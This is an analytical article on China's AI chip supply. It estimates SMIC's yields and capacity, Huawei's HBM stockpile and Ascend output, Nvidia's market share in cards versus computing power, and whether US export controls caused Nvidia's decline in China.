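At 28% yield: 10,000 × 80 × 0.28 = 224,000 dies, enough for 112,000 chips

Ten more percentage points of yield give 56% more chips from the same wafers and machines. A factory that went from 70% to 80% would gain only 14%. SMIC can therefore gain a lot from small improvements, and forecasts of its output depend heavily on its yield, which it does not publish.

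### SMIC's capacity

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this estimate conservative. The firm's earlier article, *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, had put the 2025 figure at nearly 50,000.

Huawei would need less than a tenth of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity to make its 950-series chips in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for that year includes 1.07 million of them, or 2.14 million dies. At 50 working dies per wafer, and with one package in five failing, Huawei would use about 4,400 wafers a month. Even if only 20% of dies worked, it would need about 7,800.

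But Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's capacity a more immediate constraint than chip design. This can be true for the industry even if Huawei has enough wafers. SMIC also makes phone processors, and it earns more per wafer from them because they are small and therefore yield well. A designer without Huawei's size or political backing may have to wait for capacity. The pressure could ease if Huawei moves production to its own plants. Patel and colleagues cite reports that these plants could together outproduce SMIC by 2026, though the plants were still under construction or newly equipped at the time of the reports.

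SMIC's recent results show strong demand, but they don't show how many Ascend dies it makes. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and told customers to expect higher prices. Third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state-run Global Times. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed the better-than-expected quarter to AI-related products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. SMIC can make most of those on older production lines.

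### Memory and the December 2024 controls

Each 910C also needs eight stacks of HBM. A stack is a pile of thinned memory dies connected by vertical wires. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's supply.

On December 2, 2024, the US government announced controls on HBM sales to China and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the weeks between. By then, Chinese companies had collected about 13 million foreign stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million is enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

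The export controls cover HBM2E, the older type of memory that makes up most of the stockpile, so Chinese buyers had good reason to buy it before the controls took effect. The rule's threshold is a bandwidth of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of the stack, and HBM2E has about twice that. Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E, which doesn't match this threshold.

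Some HBM has entered China since then. Patel and colleagues found that traders had shipped it attached to non-working chips so that buyers could remove the memory. They believed this route had closed by September 2025 but did not rule out others. Chinese chipmakers now pay several times the normal price for HBM from unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

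Beijing's requests also suggest that memory was the main problem. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese officials asked Washington to relax the HBM controls during trade talks in 2025, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

### How much of Huawei's 2025 output used foreign parts?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascend chips that year, 653,000 of them 910Cs. IDC later counted 812,000. Because the forecast came first, it supports IDC's figure better than a later estimate would, although IDC's analysts may have read it.

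The share of those chips that contained TSMC dies doesn't seem to have been published, but it could have been anything up to 100%. If the other 152,000 chips had one die each, Huawei needed 1.46 million dies, or about 1.8 million if a fifth of the packages failed. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2024 shipments at 507,000 chips, mostly single-die 910Bs. Even if TSMC made every die in those, Huawei would have had at least 1.9 million TSMC dies left for 2025, enough for all of that year's chips. But SMIC was also making Ascend dies by then, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026, so the share was probably below 100%.

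Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, estimated a similar stock of about 3 million TSMC dies, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* reports that the research firm TechInsights opened a 910C and found TSMC dies with older memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. This confirms that Huawei used such parts, but examining a few chips can't show how many contained them. Both memory makers said they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, which is consistent with the finding if other companies bought the memory and passed it on.

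The dependence on foreign memory is clearer. Epoch AI's model attributes all the HBM in Huawei's late-2024 and 2025 chips to the stockpile or to smuggling. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, which hold 16 GB each, and subtracts what the company used:

Huawei's stock = 13 million × 80% × 16 GB ≈ 166 million GB

Memory in finished chips = 300,000 910Bs × 64 GB + 610,000 910Cs × 128 GB ≈ 97 million GB

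Memory used, with a fifth of packages failing = 97 million ÷ 0.8 ≈ 122 million GB

The remaining 45 million GB would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM was used in place of some of the stockpile in 2025. It estimates the amount smuggled by converting unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors to memory at $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

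Huawei could have made more chips in 2025 if it had had more memory. Patel and colleagues estimate that its processor dies would have been enough for 1,175,000 chips, 46% more than they forecast it would make. In the extreme case that Huawei had shipped nothing that year and its customers had bought no replacements, Nvidia's share in IDC's count would have been 69%.

### Chinese high-bandwidth memory

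CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is the main hope for replacing the stockpile, but its schedule has slipped. In October 2025, DIGITIMES's *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap* reported that CXMT had sent Huawei samples of HBM3, which is two steps behind the newest generation, and planned mass production for 2026. By mid-2026, an industry source cited in Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* thought mass production that year was unlikely.

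CXMT then decided to start limited production of the faster HBM3E around the end of 2026, even though only 20% to 30% of its chips work, Reuters reported on October 28. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's version performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 in tests and would cost more than foreign HBM3E. Companies normally improve such a low yield before they start selling, so CXMT's decision suggests that its customers are desperate for HBM.

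*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume at the end of November. But Huawei was shipping chips with HBM under its own brand, without naming the manufacturer. It may have an unannounced Chinese supplier or be using foreign memory.

CXMT has enough factory space. Notebookcheck put its capacity in August 2026 at roughly 200,000 wafers a month for all kinds of memory, with 350,000 expected by the end of the year. A year earlier, Patel and colleagues had already put it at just over 250,000 a month, so these totals are uncertain. Either way, CXMT needs extra equipment to turn ordinary memory into HBM, and the United States restricts some of that equipment. CXMT itself was not on the Entity List when Patel and colleagues wrote, and it had stockpiled years' worth of tools.

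### Packaging and testing

Packaging workers mount the processor dies and HBM side by side on a thin base full of tiny wires, then attach the base to the package that fits on a circuit board. Engineers test the dies before packaging, so that only working ones go in, and test the finished chip afterwards.

China is stronger in packaging than in the earlier steps. Companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. Epoch AI reviewed the tools needed to stack and join dies and found that US export controls cover those that fill vertical connections with metal and some that etch them. The controls do not cover most tools for bonding, cutting and inspection.

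Packaging failures destroy parts that already passed their tests. If one package in five fails, making 610,000 working 910Cs wastes about 1.2 million stacks of HBM. Better packaging would therefore ease the memory shortage without any increase in HBM supply. Notebookcheck describes the 910C's packaging as somewhat shoddy and prone to heat problems.

### Forecasts for Huawei's output

Epoch AI's median estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 depends on four sources of memory:

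| Memory | Chips |
|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, including stock saved by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM now look doubtful. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip, so memory that CXMT starts making in November will reach customers in the spring of 2027. Without those 240,000 chips, the estimate falls to 1.26 million, still over 50% more than in 2025.

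Patel and colleagues were more pessimistic about 2026. They expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and wrote that Huawei could not reach 1 million chips without more foreign HBM. IDC counted 572,000 Huawei cards in the first half of the year alone. Huawei built the Ascend 950PR around slower memory, which Patel and colleagues had considered unsuitable for large-scale inference.

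Growth in 2027 will depend more on CXMT, because the stockpile should run out in 2026. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, according to Epoch AI. The 2026 figure is hard to reconcile with the "limited production" that Reuters describes. Huawei will also have to share this memory with Cambricon, Alibaba and others. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will get 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65% in 2028.

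### A 90% share of a market short of chips

TrendForce projects that Chinese vendors will supply 90% of China's AI accelerators, Tom's Hardware reported in August 2026 (*China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*). Two months earlier, TrendForce had forecast that foreign suppliers would keep 21% of the AI server market in 2026, according to Deng. The 90% is not comparable with IDC's 41% for 2025, because TrendForce put Chinese suppliers' share that year at 66%.

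Chinese vendors can reach 90% without making more chips if Nvidia and AMD sell fewer. IDC's 2025 figures illustrate the difference:

| | Chinese cards | Foreign cards | Total | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual 2025 | 1.65 million | 2.36 million | 4.01 million | 41% |
| Foreign sales collapse | 1.65 million | 0.18 million | 1.83 million | 90% |
| Chinese vendors replace foreign cards | 3.61 million | 0.40 million | 4.01 million | 90% |

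The 90% projection would be correct in both the second row, where Chinese customers get less than half as many cards as in 2025, and the third, where Chinese vendors make more than twice as many.

TrendForce expects shipments of Chinese high-end AI processors to grow by more than 83% in 2026. DIGITIMES forecasts faster growth, but expects low yields and an unstable supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to limit Chinese vendors to about 13% of the world market.

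Demand seems to be rising at least as quickly. Huawei's Ascend 910C had sold out by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that in September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan ($37,255) for an Ascend 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, and that Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had also raised their prices. Higher memory costs explain part of the increase, but sellers can pass on such costs more easily when customers have few alternatives. Huawei was also limiting sales abroad because of the AI chip shortage, according to *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (Компьютерное Обозрение), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report.

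Market share also differs from self-sufficiency, since IDC counts a Huawei card with a Taiwanese processor and South Korean memory as Chinese. *China chip profits jump 18.5-fold on AI demand* (Li, 2026) includes a forecast that China will be 66% self-sufficient in advanced chips by 2035. That figure covers more than AI accelerators, but it implies that China would still depend on foreign factories for about a third of its advanced chips that year.

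## How much computing power do the shares represent?

If all 2.2 million cards that Nvidia shipped in China in 2025 were H20s, Nvidia supplied about 31% of the arithmetic speed shipped there that year, and Chinese vendors supplied two-thirds. If 125,000 of the cards were top Blackwell chips and the rest were H20s, Nvidia's share was about 46%. IDC has not published which models it counted, so its figure of 55% of cards shipped fits either result.

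### Cards, money and speed

A slow, cheap card adds as much to a vendor's unit share as a fast, expensive one. Nvidia's B300, a top Blackwell chip, does as much arithmetic as 17 H20s and costs about $40,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, roughly four times as much as one H20. A company that sold one B300 instead of one H20 would have the same unit share but more revenue and a much larger share of the computing power.

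Nvidia's revenue share in 2025 was probably lower than its unit share. Its H20 sales were about $6.3 billion. If its other 1.6 million cards sold for an illustrative price of $3,000 each, its total revenue was $11.1 billion. Chinese vendors would have taken in $12.9 billion if they had all earned Cambricon's average of $7,800 per card. Nvidia would then have had 46% of the combined revenue, compared with 57% of the cards. The Chinese total is partly notional, though, because T-Head and Kunlunxin supply many of their chips to their own parent companies.

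### How the chips compare

Analysts often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, which are a chip's speed on 8-bit numbers divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second.

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion | 0.15 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 trillion | 1.0 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
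| Nvidia B300 | about 4,950 trillion | 2.5 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 665 trillion | 0.34 | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 1,500 trillion | 0.76 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | about 1,000 trillion | 0.5 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | about 1,000 trillion | 0.5 | 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| T-Head Zhenwu 810E | about 300 trillion | 0.15 | 96 GB | – |

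The H20 and H200 figures are Nvidia's specifications. The 950 series figures come from Epoch AI's analysis, and *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) gives the ratings for the 910C and B300. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists how many chips each vendor has sold and their combined H100-equivalents. The speeds for the 910B and T-Head's chip are averages, calculated by dividing the H100-equivalents by the number of chips.

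A 910C can do about five times as many calculations per second as an H20, which makes it much better for training and for processing long prompts. The H20 has faster memory, so it can produce tokens faster for a single user.

The newer Ascend 950 is slower than the 910C on 8-bit numbers. But the 910C reaches its 8-bit speed only with integers, while the 950 also handles 8-bit floating-point numbers, which cover a much wider range of values. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, trains its models in that format. According to *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026), the company has had to convert them to integers to run them on the 910C.

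Huawei's chips look better when price is considered, but how much better depends on the price used. Epoch AI assumed a price of $20,000 for the 950DT and found that the B300 offered 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar but no more memory speed per dollar. By September 2026, Huawei was quoting more than $37,000. At that price, the B300 offers over six times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much memory speed per dollar. Chinese companies can't legally import the B300, so a buyer in China would probably pay well over $40,000 for one.

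### Converting IDC's cards

The mix of models is easier to estimate for Chinese vendors than for Nvidia. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 653,000 910C cards in 2025. The calculation below treats Huawei's other 159,000 cards as 910Bs and uses ChinaTalk's averages for the other Chinese vendors.

| Vendor | Cards in 2025 | H100-equivalents per card | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
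| Huawei | 812,000 | 0.68 | 550,000 |
| T-Head | 265,000 | 0.15 | 40,000 |
| Kunlunxin | 116,000 | 0.13 | 15,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 0.26 | 30,000 |
| Hygon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX | 198,000 | 0.20 | 39,000 |
| Unnamed Chinese vendors | 140,000 | 0.18 | 25,000 |
| **All Chinese vendors** | **1.65 million** | **0.42** | **about 700,000** |

Huawei shipped half of the Chinese cards but 79% of their computing power. ChinaTalk's averages may be too low for companies that recently released faster chips, but doubling the average for every vendor except Huawei would raise the Chinese total by only a fifth.

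AMD's contribution is small. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, estimates that Chinese customers have bought 32,500 of the MI308X, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's H20, which is about 22,000 H100-equivalents. The rest of the 160,000 AMD cards in IDC's count must have been other products, which the calculation excludes.

For Nvidia, one estimate treats every card as an H20:

2.2 million × 0.15 ≈ 329,000 H100-equivalents

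This is close to the most that Nvidia's legal data-center cards could have provided. The H20 was just below the speed at which Nvidia had to notify the US government, so any data-center card it could sell without notice or a license could be at most about 1% faster. Gaming cards could be up to twice as fast, and IDC may have counted some of them.

The other estimate assumes that 125,000 of the cards were top Blackwell chips that reached China without a license:

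125,000 × 2.5 + 2,075,000 × 0.15 ≈ 623,000 H100-equivalents

The 125,000 comes from ChinaTalk's median estimate that smugglers brought 312,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. That estimate is rough. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and 90% of the results fell between 176,000 and 565,000. ChinaTalk raised its median from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. IDC may also have left smuggled cards out of its figures.

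| | Share of cards | Share of computing power, all Nvidia cards H20s | Share of computing power, 125,000 Blackwell chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 31% | 46% |
| Chinese vendors | 41% | 67% | 52% |
| AMD | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Total H100-equivalents | – | 1.05 million | 1.34 million |

Changing fewer than 6% of Nvidia's cards to Blackwell chips raises its share of the computing power by 15 points. With 157,000 Blackwell chips, or 7% of its cards, Nvidia would match the computing power of all the Chinese vendors combined. At the top of ChinaTalk's range, it would have 54% of the computing power, almost the same as its share of cards.

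The real mix of legal cards was probably weaker than the H20 calculation assumes. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government stopped sales in April 2025, and many of those arrived in 2024. If Nvidia's 2025 shipments consisted of 600,000 H20s and 1.6 million cards half as fast, with no Blackwell flagships, its share of the computing power would be about 23%.

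Measured by total memory speed instead, Nvidia ranks ahead of Huawei. If all of Nvidia's cards were H20s, together they could read 8.8 million TB per second, almost four times Huawei's 2.3 million. If only 600,000 were H20s and the other 1.6 million were small cards at an assumed 0.8 TB/s each, the total would still be 3.7 million. So in 2025 Huawei could have supplied more computing power for training while Nvidia supplied more memory speed, which matters for generating text.

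The product mix will matter even more if Beijing lets in the 600,000 H200s that Reuters' sources said were waiting in Hong Kong. They would equal about 15% of the cards shipped in 2025, but their computing power, 600,000 H100-equivalents, would nearly match what all the Chinese vendors supplied that year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

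### Inference on Chinese chips

Chinese companies have moved inference to domestic chips faster than training. DIGITIMES reported in July 2026 that Chinese vendors had taken more than half of the domestic market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

DeepSeek's use of Ascend shows how quickly inference can move to different hardware. When Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025, Western hardware still generated most of DeepSeek's tokens. In April 2026, Huawei announced that all its Ascend clusters could run DeepSeek's new V4 model, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek warned that it would have trouble meeting demand until the Ascend 950 arrived later that year.

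By December 2026 the 950s were in use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was serving substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on them. DeepSeek published figures for a two-hour period:

- The average request contained about 98,000 tokens of input.
- The median wait for the first token of the answer was 277 milliseconds.
- Each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

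The short wait partly reflects DeepSeek's software. AI agents often send the same long history again with a few new lines, and DeepSeek stores the results of its earlier calculations. 科技日报's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input was already in storage. On average, the chips had to process only about 2,800 new tokens per request:

98,400 × 2.8% ≈ 2,800

A service that receives mostly new documents would have longer waits on the same hardware. DeepSeek also didn't disclose how much of its traffic runs on Ascend or how many chips it needs, so the figures show that the service is fast but not that it is cheaper than one on Nvidia's chips.

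Cunningham estimates the number of chips. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cunningham finds this ratio of four to one reasonable for inference and too favorable to Huawei for training:

| Task | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
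|---|---|
| Memory capacity and speed | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic and inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training the most advanced models | 8 to 10 |

The GB300 is a B300 paired with Nvidia's central processor. These ratios come from Cunningham's model of the systems, and the inference range depends on which Ascend chip and which AI model are used. In the same analysis, the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the 910C uses roughly three times as much as the 950DT. If that is right, operators that replace their 910Cs with 950DTs will have less need for cheap electricity.

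Chinese data centers did not always use their domestic chips. TMTPost estimated that China's intelligent computing centers used only 32% of their available card-hours in the first half of 2024, according to ChinaTalk's summary. Companies had cut back on training new models by then, and inference had not yet grown enough to fill the unused capacity. The chip shortage in 2026 suggests that far fewer cards are idle now, though operators still have to make them perform well.

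### Training on Chinese chips

Training is harder to move because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks. One slow or faulty machine can hold up the others, and a small numerical error can spread through the whole model. In inference, each group of chips serves its own users, so a fault affects only that group's users.

When a company is reported to have "trained" a model on Ascend, this can mean pre-training or post-training, which involve very different amounts of computation. Pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, takes the most computation in a single run. In post-training, developers improve the pre-trained model, often by having it generate many answers and rewarding the good ones. Generating those answers is inference, so post-training suits Huawei's chips better than pre-training does.

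Reuters reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training, but Huawei didn't specify which stage. Huxiu (虎嗅网) reports that DeepSeek post-trained the largest version, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. Cunningham concludes that 16,000 Ascend chips could handle DeepSeek's inference and much of its post-training, but finds no proof that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Ascend chips.

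Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that an earlier attempt by DeepSeek to use Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model. Few such failures have been reported publicly, but there are probably others, since companies have little reason to announce them.

The strongest evidence for pre-training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a food-delivery and internet company. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token, which greatly reduces the work. With 35 trillion tokens of training data, the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

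6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10 trillion trillion operations

Meituan did not name the chip but said it had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. Cunningham infers that it was probably the Ascend 910B or something similar, because the 910C and 950 have more. He estimates that the run took about 1.7 million card-days, or 33 days on 50,000 cards. H100s that each sustained 400 trillion operations per second, a reasonable rate for a well-run training job, would need about 290,000 card-days for the same work. Meituan used almost six times as many card-days.

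Meituan says it finished the run without going back to an earlier saved version of the model. Nobody outside the company can check that, and Meituan did not publish the run's duration or the rate of hardware failures. LongCat performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best models. The run is still good evidence that a large Chinese company can pre-train a very large model on domestic hardware if it is willing to use extra chips and do extra engineering.

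A more ambitious model would take longer. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in 2026, in about 49 days. The range is 33 to 146 days, depending on how smoothly the run goes. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in five days. The final run may be a fifth or less of the computing a new model requires, because developers first test many designs on smaller models. A lab that can test an idea in one day instead of ten will also learn faster, which may be why DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to keep Nvidia's chips for their most important training.

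### Moving code from CUDA to CANN

Software makes up part of the gap between rated and actual speed. A developer can often get a PyTorch model to run on CANN, Huawei's counterpart to CUDA, fairly quickly. Getting it to run well takes much longer:

1. Engineers find the operations that CANN lacks or runs slowly, and rewrite them for Ascend's arithmetic units and on-chip memory.
2. They change how the chips exchange data, since Huawei's clusters have different links from Nvidia's.
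3. They convert number formats that the chip can't handle and check that the model's answers haven't become worse.
4. For training, they compare long runs on both kinds of chip to find small differences that build up over time.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". An engineer who gets an unexpected result therefore has to consider that Huawei's software may be at fault. A mature library that thousands of other companies use is much less likely to be the cause.

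Suppose a company pays 50 engineers $150,000 each to spend a year moving its code to CANN. The total is $7.5 million, or $750 per card if the company has 10,000 cards. If it has only 1,000, the cost is $7,500 per card, about the price of another Cambricon card.

DeepSeek decided in December 2026 to publish its inference code for Ascend, which should reduce this expense for others. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026) reports that Huawei had previously had to do much of the adaptation itself, with slow returns. DeepSeek's code includes routines tuned for Ascend and a scheduler that prepares the next batch of work while the chip is still processing the current one. But it leaves out some of what makes DeepSeek's own service fast, including the system that stores earlier calculations across many machines. The code also covers only inference, so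 it does little for a company that wants to train models on Ascend.

Weaker software lowers the Chinese vendors' share of usable computing power. Huawei has reported using about 30% of its chips' theoretical speed in a large training run. If we assume Nvidia's cards reach 40%, a Chinese H100-equivalent provides three-quarters as much usable computing power as an Nvidia one. The Chinese share in the H20 calculation would then fall from 67% to about 60%. With 125,000 Blackwell chips, it would fall from 52% to about 45%, while Nvidia's would rise from 46% to about 53%.

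### How much computing power China has

Even the larger total for 2025 is modest by American standards. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 23 million H100-equivalents for customers worldwide in 2026 and Huawei 880,000, or less than 4% as much. Huawei will make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, so most of the difference comes from Nvidia's chips being faster.

Cottier and Bye estimated the computing power of Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out how much power the servers could draw. They then used Huawei's sales over time to estimate which chips were inside. They estimated that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents in total, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents.

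That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Colossus 2 has the computing power of roughly 1.1 million H100s. If all the Nvidia cards in IDC's 2025 count were H20s, the 4 million cards from all vendors would together have slightly less computing power than Colossus 2.

Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers. Cottier and Bye found only two others that probably match or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, when a building for up to 100,000 accelerators should open. Having many chips in one place helps a company train a very large model, though a country can also have a lot of computing power spread across smaller sites.

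*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's overall advantage over China in computing power at nine to one, while Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The gap in spending is a little narrower. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* estimates that China's investment in AI infrastructure is 15% to 20% of America's, and projects that Chinese investment will reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026.

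### Computing power rented abroad

Such ratios depend on whether one includes chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented or otherwise used abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 |
| Foreign chips bought legally | about 460,000 |
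| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

By this estimate, Chinese vendors supplied half of the computing power inside China, but only 32% of what Chinese companies can use when chips abroad are included. Most of the chips abroad are advanced models that the United States does not allow into China, and IDC's count of shipments to China would normally exclude them.

The estimate for chips abroad is the least certain of the four. ChinaTalk gives a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million and adds an allowance for unidentified data centers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese companies and apparently do not report it to the US government either.

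Chinese companies seem able to use this capacity for large-scale training, since the chips in a training run mainly communicate with one another inside the data center. ChinaTalk doubts that they can, because of delays in long-distance communication. 虎嗅网 reports that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 80 TB of data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. Chinese companies later rented remotely from data centers in Southeast Asia and northern Europe.

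On November 19, 2026, the US government restricted this practice. 虎嗅网 reports that a foreign data center now needs a license to provide a company headquartered in China with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, or about 750 H100s. Existing customers have until about February 2027. Moonshot has reportedly given up a $150 million lease of B300s in Indonesia. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule as a serious threat to Chinese developers.

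If companies replace Nvidia chips they rent abroad with Ascend chips in China, IDC will count more cards in China and a higher share for Chinese chipmakers. Those companies could still end up with less computing power, because it takes more than three Ascend 910Cs to do as much arithmetic as one Nvidia B300.

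## Did the export controls cause the fall, and did they backfire?

US export controls probably caused much of the fall in Nvidia's share up to the middle of 2025. Since then, the Chinese government has done at least as much as the US government to keep Nvidia's best legal chips out of China. The controls were meant to limit China's computing power, so they could succeed even if Nvidia lost the Chinese market. China still has far less computing power than the United States, and the dispute over whether the controls backfired is mostly about whether that gap will last.

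### Three explanations

China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026) lists US and Chinese government restrictions among the causes of Nvidia's decline. A third possible cause is that Chinese chips got better. All three explanations can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence for | Evidence against |
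|---|---|---|---|
| US limits on supply | Sales drop when Washington stops a chip and recover when it relents | H20 sales in China went from $4.6 billion in one quarter to nothing in the next | H20 sales stayed tiny after Washington issued licenses in August 2025 |
| Beijing's pressure on buyers | Sales stay low after Washington relents, although companies still want the chips | Weak H20 sales in late 2025; rationed H200s in 2026 | Nvidia was already losing share in 2024, before the national measures |
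| Better Chinese chips | Chinese vendors gain gradually, and buyers lose interest in Nvidia | Rising Chinese shipments; DeepSeek's use of Ascend for inference | Applications to send China millions of American chips in 2026 |

### What happened in 2024 and 2025

The first US rules did little to Nvidia's share, because the A800 and H800 were nearly as good as the chips they replaced. The share fell in 2024, when Nvidia had to sell the much slower H20 instead.

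Nvidia may have shipped twice as many cards in China that year as in 2022, so the controls were making each card worse but not yet reducing the number it could sell. Chris McGuire, in his analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60% as well as Nvidia's H100. That makes it a poor substitute for an H100, but a good one for an H20 if the buyer mainly needs fast arithmetic. Some of the apparent Chinese improvement is therefore an effect of US policy, since Huawei only had to compete with the chips Nvidia was allowed to sell.

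The H20 stop of April 2025 is the clearest evidence for the US explanation. By Nvidia's figures, it cost the company about $10.5 billion in H20 sales by late July. At $11,000 per card, the middle of the reported price range:

Lost H20s = $10.5 billion ÷ $11,000 ≈ 955,000 cards

Nvidia's 2025 share with those cards = (2.2 + 0.955) ÷ (4.01 + 0.955) ≈ 64%

The American stop would then have reduced Nvidia's 2025 market share by about nine points. This estimate may be too high. It implies sales of $96 million a day, 50% more than Nvidia's rate before the stop, so customers were probably ordering ahead. At the earlier rate, Nvidia's share without the stop would have been 61%.

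Both figures assume that Chinese vendors would have sold as many cards anyway. On the same assumption, Beijing's advice against the H20 later in the year lowered Nvidia's share by about four points. Adding back the cards Nvidia lost to both governments' actions gives it a share of 64% to 66%, close to the roughly 66% it seems to have had in 2024. So better Chinese chips may explain little of the fall in 2025, although Nvidia would have had to ship many more cards to keep its share.

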